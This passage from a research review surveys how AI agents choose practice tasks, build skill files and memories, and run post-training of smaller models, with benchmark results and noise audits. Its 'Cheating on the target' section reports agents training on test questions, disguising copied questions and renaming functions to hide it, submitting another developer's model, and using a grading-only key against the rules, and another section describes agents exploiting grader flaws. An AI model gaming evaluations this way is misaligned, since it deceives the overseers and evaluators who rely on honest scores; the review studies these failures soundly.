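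The trained model is compared with only one other designer, the untrained copy of Qwen3-4B. In its first redesign, the untrained copy put all the puzzles on grids up to 6×6. The trained model kept all eight sizes but gave the 10×10 grid only 5% of the puzzles, and later 3%, apparently because puzzles of that size were still too hard to learn much from. The trained model seems to have judged better what was learnable, although the untrained copy may just have taken the prompt too literally. The prompt told both designers to make sure the learner had mastered simple tasks before moving to harder ones.

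One of the six prompts also included the model's own summary of why it had chosen its previous settings. That prompt ranked fifth. The model tended to keep its earlier explanation even when the failure counts supported a different one.

*SPADE* (2026) trains the designer as well. A single model writes practice environments as code and learns to solve them, and it earns a reward for designing environments at the edge of what it can solve. Its average score on reasoning and coding tests rose by 5.2 points with 4 billion parameters, 5.7 with 8 billion and 8.1 with 30 billion. Some of these gains may come from extra training of any kind, but SPADE's lead over the best fixed set of environments also grew with model size. The designer doesn't have to predict what an environment will teach, since the reward can correct its choices over time.

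### What adaptive choice can save in theory

These experiments use particular games and small models. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* examines how much a learner could save in principle by choosing its problems from a large set. Its method trains models in rounds. After each round, a checker finds the problems that the existing models tend to get wrong, and the next model trains mainly on those. The models vote on the final answers. If each round removed half of the remaining errors, seven rounds would bring the error rate below 1%.

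Suppose first that the learner can ask a teacher for worked solutions. Leaving out factors that grow only slowly, the number it needs is:

without choice: d / ε

with choice: d

Here ε is the learner's target error rate, and d measures how complex the set of possible models is. At a target error of 1%, choosing which problems to solve reduces the number of solutions the learner must write out by a factor of about 100. The learner still needs d / ε problems, but most of them only need to go through the checker, which takes much less work than writing out a solution.

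In the second case there is no teacher. The learner makes many attempts with a starting model and keeps the correct ones, much as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The number of attempts is then:

without choice: d × C / ε

with choice: d × C + d / ε

The new quantity, C, describes how weak the starting model is. If the model has at least a 1 in 100 chance of producing the right reasoning on each problem, C is 100. With an error target of 1%, the learner then needs 10,000 × d attempts without choice and 200 × d with it, which is 50 times fewer. If the starting model already finds the right reasoning most of the time, C is close to 1 and choice saves almost nothing.

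The proofs assume that the checker never makes a mistake and that some model in the set could solve every problem. The second case also requires the starting model to have some chance of solving each problem. These assumptions rule out the noise trap because they make every problem learnable, so the learner can safely concentrate on the problems it fails.

The learner looks only at its current mistakes and doesn't predict anything either, so the theory supports adaptive choice but doesn't show that foresight is needed.

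Designing new problems can save even more. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) study problems made of a long chain of steps, such as adding a list of numbers on a clock face. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts, but 10 steps about once in three. The learner therefore cuts long problems into short ones, learns to solve those, and joins the solutions. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the starting model then needs a reasonable chance of success only on the short problems.

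This is a clear case of practice that is valuable for what it makes possible later. It also suggests a way past the limit that Chae and colleagues describe, since the learner can build a full solution from parts even if finding that solution was almost impossible at the start. However, the proof relies on any stretch of a long problem being a complete short problem, which holds because every step follows the same fixed rule and depends only on the current state and the next input. Most research problems in mathematics can't be divided this way.

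### Predicting another learner and predicting oneself

Pappalardo and colleagues' study is evidence that a language model can foresee how *another* learner will learn. Gemini predicted how a small network would learn a game, and it had a detailed account of the rules to draw on.

Predictions about other learners are not always this useful. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had 11 language models forecast how training runs would continue. In predicting error during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples), the best models scored 0.63 to 0.65 on a measure of forecasting skill, compared with 0.55 for a specialised curve-fitting method. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, the closed models scored between −0.15 and 0.43, and the lowest score came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the best on fine-tuning.

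The strongest models could also match finished curves to the training settings that produced them, with 82% to 86% accuracy. When the researchers made the same matches using the models' forecasts, accuracy was close to chance. So the models knew something about how settings affect training but couldn't use it to make good predictions. Choosing practice tasks requires such predictions, although ranking a few stepping stones may be easier than forecasting a whole curve.

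From Trainee to Trainer seems closer to showing a model's foresight about itself, and Chen and colleagues describe the trained model's advantage over its untrained copy as a form of "self-aware learning". But the prompt asks the model to analyse the progress of "an AI model", so it may not have treated the failures as its own. The trained model had also practised the puzzles, unlike the untrained copy, so its better choices may have come from knowing more about them. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving the same failure counts to a different model that was equally good at the puzzles.

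In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made comparisons of this kind for behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models to predict their own rates in different situations and measured the correlation with the real rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Models scored 0.04 when given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when shown the exact test questions. They did just as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves. An outside model that read a record of a model's past behaviour also predicted that model's behaviour better (0.28) than the model itself did from the same record (0.19).

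One of their nine tests comes closer to planning practice, because it asked models to predict how well they would do in different subjects. Models that saw the questions scored 0.43. Using the average of other models' measured results as the prediction scored 0.83. Most models find the same subjects hard, so little about a model's results was particular to that model. If learning works the same way, a good general theory of what models find difficult might be nearly as useful for planning practice as self-knowledge.

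Some evidence suggests, however, that a model has some access to facts about itself that an outsider lacks, though it may need training to use them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict how a particular model would answer hypothetical questions. A model trained to predict its own answers did better than other models trained to predict them.

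Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This problem is greater for a model that plans its own practice, because the practice is meant to change the model.

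## Agents that gain skills without retraining

The language models described so far learned through changes to their weights, but an agent can also learn by keeping files while its weights stay the same. It works out how to do something, saves the method as a program or notes, and reads the file back into its prompt when a similar task comes up. Developers usually call such a file a skill if it describes a procedure, and a memory if it records lessons from past attempts.

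### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early agent of this kind around GPT-4. It played Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools from them, by repeating a cycle:

1. GPT-4 read a description of the player's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures, and proposed the next task, such as mining three pieces of iron ore.
2. It wrote a program for the task, using up to five relevant programs from its library, and ran it in the game.
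3. A second GPT-4 session checked whether the task had succeeded and suggested a fix if it hadn't. After four failed versions, Voyager moved on to another task.
4. A program that worked went into the library, where later programs could build on it.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with random ones, the agent found 93% fewer items. The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so the agent could eventually get any of them. But with tasks in random order, it could easily be assigned a diamond sword before it had a wooden pickaxe.

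This is close to a choice effect, and a very large one, but order matters unusually much in Minecraft because so many items require others first. A fairer test would draw at random from the tasks possible at the time. GPT-4 had also learned a lot about Minecraft in training, so it didn't have to discover a good order by playing.

Checking mattered almost as much as choosing. Without the second GPT-4 session, the agent found 73% fewer items.

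The library's effect was clearest in a new world, where the agent started with an empty inventory and faced four new tasks. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it, but it was faster with the library, making a diamond pickaxe in 19 rounds instead of 36. AutoGPT, another agent running on GPT-4, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Some of Voyager's skill was therefore stored in the library's files, in a form another agent could use.

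People set the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. They supplied functions for basic actions such as mining a block, and ruled out building and planting tasks because the agent couldn't check them without seeing the screen. Within those limits, GPT-4 chose the tasks and graded the results.

### OpenSkill

Most work is less well documented than Minecraft, so a model may not know enough to write a useful skill. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests agents on practical tasks in 11 fields, including finance and cybersecurity, with and without skill files. Files written by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that files models wrote for themselves lowered the success rate by 1.3 points in early results from the same benchmark.

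Models can also make good skill files worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote expert skills for thirty rounds without testing them on any task, and success on SkillsBench fell by 15 points on average. Each rewrite brought the text closer to what the model would have written on its own, and the models first removed the content they wouldn't have thought of. Restoring that content recovered much of the loss.

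Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkill*, therefore had an agent look for knowledge elsewhere. It receives a task's instructions and files, but no answers, examples or marks. It then prepares in four steps:

1. **Research.** A search tool gathers documentation, code and advice from the web. A second search collects facts for checking results, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the known output of a standard function.
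2. **Writing.** The agent turns the research into one to four skills, made up of instructions and scripts.
3. **Testing.** The agent tries the skills. A separate session of the model sees the output, but not how the agent produced it, and writes tests from the collected facts and its own calculations.
4. **Repair.** If a test fails, the agent revises the skills. If the failure seems to come from missing knowledge instead of a bug, the system searches again. It allows three rounds of repair.

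A fresh agent then attempts the task five times with the finished skills, and the benchmark's hidden tests mark the results.

Yan and colleagues describe the tests as a practice environment, but the agent practises on the same task it is later tested on, like a student who gets the exam question in advance and can use the library but not the answer key. The results therefore show how well the agent prepares for a known task, which is narrower than learning a subject. The table gives average scores in percent, first for Claude Opus 4.6 and then for GPT-5.2. SocialMaze tests social reasoning and ScienceWorld simulates science experiments.

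| Skills available | SkillsBench | SocialMaze | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 / 25.0 | 81.6 / 66.6 | 87.1 / 78.0 |
| Written in one go from the model's own knowledge | 23.9 / 32.2 | 80.4 / 67.6 | 88.0 / 75.9 |
| Best competing automatic method | 34.7 / 33.3 | 81.0 / 69.8 | 88.7 / 83.1 |
| OpenSkill | 43.6 / 42.1 | 82.7 / 70.7 | 90.0 / 85.3 |
| Written by people | 44.5 / 44.8 | – | – |

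On SkillsBench, OpenSkill almost matched the human-written skills. None of the competing methods searched the web, so some of OpenSkill's lead may come from having more information. The gains varied by field. On health tasks, Opus 4.6's score rose from 24.8% to 69.6%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 29.2% to 27.9%. On manufacturing tasks, both models scored zero with and without OpenSkill.

The improvement on SocialMaze was small, and it disappeared when either search or tests were removed. Opus 4.6 scored 80.6% with search but no tests, 80.8% with tests but no search, and 74.5% with neither, all below the 81.6% it scored with no skills. Allowing up to ten rounds of repair reduced the full system's score to 78.0%, probably because the skills began to fit the agent's own tests too closely.

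Without any changes, the skill files that Opus 4.6 wrote also helped four weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, on SkillsBench.

### How well the agent marked its own work

Yan and colleagues compared the agent's own tests with the hidden ones on 84 SkillsBench tasks.

| | Hidden tests: success | Hidden tests: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests: pass | 33 | 25 |
| Own tests: fail | 8 | 18 |

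The agent succeeded on 49% of the tasks overall, including 57% of those where its own tests passed and 31% of those where they failed. Passing its own tests was therefore weak evidence that the skills worked. On 25 tasks, the agent's own tests passed but it failed the task. In 12 of these, the work was mostly right but failed a few of the hidden tests. In another 11, it was only partly right, for example a correctly formatted file with wrong numbers.

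Opus 4.6 judged that, in a sample of 15 tasks, the agent's tests covered 120 of the 135 things the human-written tests checked. The agent seems to have identified what to check more often than it found the right answer.

### Lessons that depend on luck and order

Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee that an agent will write itself useful lessons. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write down lessons after each task, and told them truthfully whether they had succeeded. The main tests used GPT-5-mini on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop and a map service. One of the methods, ReasoningBank, saves lessons from successes and failures and looks up the relevant ones before each new task.

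With the tasks in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised average success from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. That order happens to run roughly from easy to hard, which gave the agent an unplanned curriculum. In two shuffled orders, success fell to 49.8% and 50.7%, worse than with no memory. Two other models also did worse with memory than without it in a shuffled order. On a related benchmark with visual tasks, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in every order.

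Memory also usually made results less consistent. On the map tasks, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. One cause was that the agent sometimes estimated driving distance from straight-line distance when the map site failed to load a route. This occasionally gave an accepted answer, so the agent saved the method and used it again. The earlier this happened in a run, the more the agent reused the method.

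Vague tasks led to other bad lessons. One task asked the agent to "show me something" for tooth grinding, which meant finding a mouth guard in the shop. The agent gave medical advice instead and failed. It then recorded that it should ask about a patient's symptoms before giving such advice, a sensible lesson that didn't help with shopping. Ye and colleagues gave the marking criteria, error messages and clearer instructions to the part of the system that writes lessons. This recovered 2.9 of the 5.0 points lost in one shuffled order and 1.1 of the 4.1 lost in the other.

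### Can an agent recognise an improvement?

ReasoningBank keeps every lesson it writes. Other systems test a new version of their files and keep it only if it scores higher. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can write helpful files but the scores are too noisy to identify them.

Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands, and tested each skill 16 times on ten new tasks. Average success was 49.2%, and choosing the best skill for each task raised it to 61.8%. Most of that rise was luck, because the highest of 100 noisy scores would be above average even if all the skills were equally useful. After allowing for this, they found that choosing the best skill gave a real advantage of a little over 3 percentage points.

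A further test used another 100 skills to see whether an agent could find the better ones. When the agent compared two skills using one attempt with each, it picked the better one 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better.

These mistakes build up over a long run. In the Terminal-Bench runs, the agent judged new files on 18 tasks with one attempt at each, so one lucky success added 5.6 points. The agent kept the version with the higher score, which was often just the luckier one. In repeated runs of two methods, the scores the agents measured rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when Zeng and colleagues retested the same files more carefully, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

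Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. In 171 published results, the new method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs of each method.

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues searched the improved files for the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible and gave only that to the original agent. It typically recovered 90% of the gain, usually by exploiting a flaw in the grading. One spreadsheet grader, for instance, treated every formula as an empty cell, so an agent could score higher by entering plain values. After the researchers fixed the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

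The tests of how agents choose between files covered only Terminal-Bench, and the problem should be smaller where success is easier to see. Voyager, for example, could check its inventory for a new item, and many of its programs did something it couldn't do before. OpenSkill's gain on SkillsBench is also too large to be luck. Human-written skills produce a similar gain, which suggests that OpenSkill's is real, but OpenSkill should still get the same audit.

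Recent models can still benefit from revising their files. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot, and its success rate on six hard tasks rose from 88.3% to 93.3% after an update to its saved skill. However, a gain of five points could easily be noise, and successive updates didn't always help in simulation.

### What a test of the bare model misses

An agent's files can change what it can do without changing its weights. A tester who evaluates only the bare model for dangerous capabilities will get about the same score before and after the agent builds a library of skill files, even though the agent may score much higher with the library. In *SkillsBench*, human-written files raised scores by 4.1 to 25.7 points, depending on the model and the software around it. An agent can also gain a skill it has never practised by copying another agent's files, as AutoGPT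 did with Voyager's library.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests the same fixed model with and without its saved skill document. The difference in performance shows how much the document helps or hurts. To measure the effect of letting the agent choose its own practice tasks, researchers would also need to test the model with a skill document from an agent that practised on randomly chosen tasks.

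Even an ability or safety test that includes an agent's files covers only the files as they were that day, and its results may not hold for another agent built on the same model. In one part of WebArena, three runs by Ye and colleagues started with the same model, the same tasks and an empty memory, but their success rates ended up as much as 7.8 percentage points apart.

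## Agents that run the whole training process

Skill files extend what an agent can do without changing its weights. But an agent that can write code and use a computer can also change a model's weights by gathering data, writing a training script and starting a training run. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents do this. The agent usually runs on a leading model and trains a much smaller one.

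### PostTrainBench

A base model, which is a language model that has only learned to continue text, often ignores instructions or answers in the wrong format. Developers turn it into a usable assistant through post-training, which includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can do this work alone.

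The agent receives a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark, and ten hours on one H100 AI chip. It can search the web, collect or write training data, and use any training method. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that the agent gets no starter code or human help. It is not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a model that someone else has post-trained. There are four base models and seven benchmarks, which make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

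The overall score is a weighted average over the seven benchmarks:

weight = 1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the version that the developer post-trained. Rank and colleagues then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there were only two benchmarks. On the first, the base model scores 10% and the official model 90%. On the second, they score 0% and 20%. The gaps are 80 and 20 points, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that reaches 50% on the first and 5% on the second gets 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14%. The same formula gives the base model 2% and the official model 34%, so the agent has closed 12 of the 32 points between them, or 37.5%. This is the average of the 50% of the gap it closed on the first benchmark and the 25% it closed on the second. Without the weights, benchmarks on which post-training adds dozens of points would dominate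 the result.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Best agent, paper of March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Best agent, conference version | 27.9% |
| Official models | 51.1% |

The best agent in March was Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure, from the version of *PostTrainBench* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, means that the best agent closed 47% of the gap between the base and official models. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) included the newer agents Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparisons on the same 28 combinations, so 27.9% is not the current limit.

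Even a score of 27.9% may not require the trained model to gain much new ability. A few examples in the prompt close about a quarter of the gap without any training. Rank and colleagues expect scores around 30% to be fairly easy to reach, because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Much higher scores would probably require reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's output.

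### What the agents chose to do

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents also used reinforcement learning, always after supervised fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents spent most of their effort on data and settings, and Opus 4.6 typically wrote at least three versions of its training script per task.

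*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes six tasks that call for more ambitious methods. In the hardest, the small model must act in an environment and learn from its own attempts. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one agent raised the model's score from 6.0 to 93.3 by training it first with imitation and then with reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. But this was the only task on which that kind of reinforcement learning gave the best final result. On DeepSearchQA, the gain of 2.75 points was within the noise.

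The agents in PostTrainBench also decided when to stop, and many stopped too early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped well before 10 hours had passed.

### Cheating on the target

Rank and colleagues had a language model check each run's code and data for cheating. A run that broke the rules received the untrained base model's score. In the extended tests, the checker raised 23 flags across five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent in that version, received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

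Most often, agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them. Some copied test questions into data they labelled as synthetic, and in one case Opus 4.6 also renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After its own attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted a developer's post-trained model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with an OpenAI key meant only for grading. It had noted about four and a half hours earlier that the rules forbade this, but Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

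One kind of violation resembles good teaching. Opus 4.6 looked up which test questions the small model had got wrong and wrote practice material aimed at those failures, as a good tutor does with homework. This was cheating only because the failures came from the test itself. An agent that chooses practice material therefore needs one set of questions to study and another that it never sees.

Cheating also complicates the benchmark's most impressive result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of using software tools, while Google's official version scores 67%. But the agent trained three of the four base models on BFCL test data, apparently because the public dataset labels its test questions "train". The comparison is also uneven because the agent worked only on BFCL, while Google was building a general assistant.

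### Adding human know-how

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a toolkit based on what experienced engineers know about training. It has modules for data preparation, training, evaluation, and planning and record-keeping. Among other things, the agent must check how the benchmark formats its questions before building a dataset, and try a small run before a large one. The table gives PostTrainBench scores in percent. Codex and OpenCode are programs that let a model work at a command line.

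| Agent | Command line only | With the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The weakest agent gained the most. GPT-5.4's gain of 3.7 points is about as large as the variation Rank and colleagues found between repeated runs of one agent, but results were better with the toolkit in all three comparisons.

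The toolkit raised scores but gave the agent less independence. It fixes the training software, requires fine-tuning to update all the weights, and allows reinforcement learning only when recent results support it. Before each round, the agent has to name the main problem, choose a change and say what would count as success. Liu and van der Schaar would call much of this extrinsic metacognition, because people wrote the planning procedure and the agent fills it in. Testers should remove the toolkit if they want to know what the agent can do unaided, though it would help a developer who wants the best small model.

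Yu and colleagues also removed one module at a time, using GPT-5.4 and the base model Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No toolkit | 26.7 |
| Full toolkit | 32.6 |
| Without data preparation | 29.1 |
| Without evaluation | 24.0 |
| Without planning and records | 24.1 |
| Without training | 20.2 |

The data module is for choosing and preparing practice material, and removing it lowered the score the least. Without it, the agent still chose data but generated synthetic examples only 4 times instead of 22. With each of the other three incomplete toolkits, the agent scored lower than with no toolkit. Either the modules depend heavily on one another or the scores are too noisy to rank the modules.

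### Deciding what to try next

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent decides after each round of training whether to continue, change course or give up. The agent starts with a base model and a minimal scaffold (the code that connects the model to its tools) and can change either. It has 24 hours, four H20 chips, and $100 to spend on a stronger model that can produce training examples. The tasks cover software repair, command-line work, operating apps, customer service, and tool use with memory.

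Xiao and colleagues divided each set of tasks into three parts. The agent can study the first part in detail. It can test its work on the second part as it goes, but sees only a score. The third part stays hidden and determines the result. If an audit confirms cheating, the result counts the agent's scaffold but not its trained weights.

Five agents each attempted each of the five kinds of task three times, working on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The untouched system averaged 1.1%, and a reference system with the developer's post-trained model averaged 37.4%. The last column of the table covers only runs where the agent submitted trained weights, and shows how many points those weights added on average over the base weights with the same scaffold.

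| Agent | Average score | Share of the gap closed | Training jobs per run | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.2% | 83% | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.2% | 64% | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.2% | 31% | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.4% | 23% | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9% | 19% | 6.9 | 2.9 |

The best agents trained the least and submitted trained weights less often. GPT-6 Astra submitted them in 7 of 15 runs and Kimi K3 in 14, so Astra's average gain comes partly from discarding training that hadn't worked.

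Most of the improvement came from the scaffold. Across the 53 systems without an integrity problem, the agents' scaffolds raised the average score from 1.2% to 16.9%, and their trained weights raised it further to 21.8%. The developer's post-trained model reached 33.9% with the same scaffolds, so better training could have added much more. On software repair and command-line tasks, Astra tried training in all six runs, found each time that training had made the model worse, and submitted the base weights.

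The first version that an agent tested usually accounted for about three quarters of the agent's total gain, and later versions seldom added much. Some slowdown is inevitable, because if five versions differ only by luck, the fifth has only a one in five chance of being the best so far. Xiao and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling the order of the versions within each run. Agents set new records more often than in the shuffled runs during the first half of the later rounds, but not during the second half.

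Xiao and colleagues conclude that current agents can improve a system once but can't yet use results from the improved system to improve it again. A simpler explanation for part of this is that the starting scaffolds were minimal, so the first round could fix the most obvious faults. A human engineer might show the same pattern, but the main results include no human engineers for comparison.

Their comparison of two agents is more informative about judgement. On the command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-Max trained a model and found no gain. It decided that it needed more data, so it built a larger training set and trained again. Astra gave up on training after it lowered the score in one comparison. The two runs ended with nearly the same result, so Astra's better decision saved work without raising the score. Qwen also tended to compare versions on the tasks that had supplied its training data, so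 it couldn't tell whether a model had improved or had memorised the answers.

Retraining is sometimes necessary because the weights and the scaffold come to depend on each other. In one Astra run on the app tasks, the model solved five more tasks with trained weights than with the base weights. After Astra revised the scaffold, the model solved four fewer tasks with those trained weights than with the base weights. After further training on attempts made with the new scaffold, it solved four more than with the base weights. An agent's record of what training achieved can therefore become outdated as soon as the agent changes something else.

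### Training the judgement itself

Practice might help agents that choose poor next steps. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) creates post-training tasks for agents, so that a model can learn from records of their work instead of depending on a toolkit. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on choosing which change to try.

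Their proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a recipe for training a small language model from scratch, along with the results of earlier experiments, and suggests a change. The change may affect the model's architecture, its training objective or the algorithm that updates its weights. GPT-6 Astra turns the suggestion into code, and a training run measures the result on text held back from training:

gain = error with the reference recipe − error with the changed recipe

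SOAR also rewarded measured gains, but its practice runs lasted only ten steps. Here a single run can take 45 GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues estimate that ordinary reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such runs and cost over $16 million. They therefore rewarded gains predicted by GPT-6 Sol, which had the records of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At three points during training, they ran the proposals it rated highest and added the true results to its records. The whole process used 200 real experiments.

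Adding new results made the reward more reliable. In a version that kept only the original 100 records, the predictor at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to suggest changes that the predictor overrated, much as Bailey and colleagues' proposer had learned to write cluttered theorems. With updated records, accuracy was still 61%.

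Lin and colleagues then tested the proposer with real training runs on recipes it had not seen. The table shows the gains, in thousandths of a bit per byte, for models that write text one token at a time.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| The same, with 300 experimental records in the prompt | 4.0 | 40.8% |
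| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with the 300 records | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained proposer also came first on diffusion models, which produce text by refining many tokens at once. On a family of models left out of its training, its average gain was 53.7, against 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records. Training Qwen just to imitate past proposals didn't reliably help, even when Lin and colleagues used only the successful ones. This training lowered the average gain on the models in the table and raised it slightly on diffusion models.

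This is good evidence that practice can improve a model's judgement about which changes will help. GPT-6 Sol supplied the predictions, but the trained proposer outperformed it, so the proposer must have learned to do more than copy GPT-6 Sol's suggestions. On the models in the table, though, the proposer beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 51.7% of the test situations, so its higher average came from larger gains and not from winning more often. Lin and colleagues tested single proposals, but a long research project would also require the agent to combine changes and recover from mistakes.

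### From training a model to directing one's own learning

Checking each of these experiments against the five decisions shows how far it supports the claim that AI systems can already direct their own learning.

| Decision | PostTrainBench | AutoTrainess | CoEvoBench | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | People | People |
| Tasks | Agent | Agent, within a set procedure | Agent | People |
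| Grading | People | People | People | People |
| Training method | Agent | Mostly people | Agent | Agent |
| Stopping point | Agent, within 10 hours | Agent, within 10 hours | Agent, within 24 hours | People |

The agents in PostTrainBench and CoEvoBench control more of the training process than Absolute Zero's model did, since they also choose the method and when to stop. But people always name the skill and supply the test, so no agent has to notice that it lacks an ability, decide that the ability is worth having, or work out how to recognise success.

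The agent also improves a different model from the one it runs on. Claude Opus 4.6 can already solve most of the problems it prepares a 4-billion-parameter model to solve, so it can write good examples and recognise good answers. This is closer to teaching than to learning. An agent learning something new to it would lack this expertise, and would be more like SOAR's proposer, which wrote wrong answers to nearly two-thirds of its own questions.

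The distinction would matter less if the agent could use the model it had trained. An agent that is bad at some narrow task could train a small specialist model for it and call that model when needed, as it might use a skill file. The combined system would gain a skill without any change to the agent's own weights. PostTrainBench's tool-use result suggests that narrow specialists can be good, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would think of making one, or could make one for a task beyond its own abilities.

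It is also hard to separate an agent's skill at choosing what a model should practise from its engineering skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, barely above the untrained models, though it presumably had similar ideas about useful data in both. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended without a working model, so they don't show whether it had chosen suitable data. An agent can also score well by fixing the answer format, without thinking much about what the model most needs to practise.

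To measure a choice effect, a test would have to give every agent the same working training script, let it select only the data, and compare its selection with a random one. The main results of these benchmarks don't include that comparison, so they are better evidence about how well an agent can do AI development than about how well it can decide what it should learn. Shevlane and colleagues already list AI development as a dangerous capability.

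## How to tell real self-improvement from noise

A language model's output is partly random, so its score changes from one test to the next even without training. Many of the gains in the earlier experiments are only a few points, and some could be due to this randomness. Zeng and colleagues found that agents rewriting their own files often kept a version that had scored well by luck instead of a better one. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar errors in models that train on their own answers.

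They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds. Each round used 256 mathematics problems, and the model learned to imitate a selection of solutions to them. The main comparison was between three sources of solutions:

- STaR keeps the model's own solutions that reach the known correct answer.
- Majority-vote training has the model answer each problem eight times and keeps a solution that agrees with its most common answer, right or wrong.
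- Distillation uses correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. This isn't self-improvement, but it shows whether the audit can detect learning when a model gets outside help.

People chose the practice problems in all three cases. Only majority-vote training left the grading to the model.

### The frozen control

A frozen control is a copy of the model that takes the same tests as the trained one but receives no training, so any change in its results must be noise.

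The simplest way to look for changes is to give a model one attempt at each problem before training and one after, then count the problems gained and lost. Xu and colleagues tested a frozen control this way on 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. The model appeared to gain six problems and lose nine, even though it received no training between attempts.

This happened even though the model always picked its most likely next word, which should give the same answer every time. It happened mainly because servers process many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. In a separate test, the verdict changed on 16 of the 200 problems when the requests ran together and on 4 when they ran one at a time.

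Xu and colleagues therefore gave the model 128 attempts at each problem. In tests after the first, a problem counted as solved if the success rate was at least 59% and as unsolved if it was below 41%. If the rate was in between, the problem kept its previous status, so that small movements around 50% wouldn't count as gains or losses. Under this rule, the frozen control gained no problems and lost one.

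### Problems gained and lost

A model's average score can rise even as the model gets worse at many problems. To measure these losses, Xu and colleagues collected 1,163 problems that the original model solved about half the time.

| Version | Gained | Lost | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen control (typical result) | 10 | 8 | About 55% |
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Majority-vote training | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |

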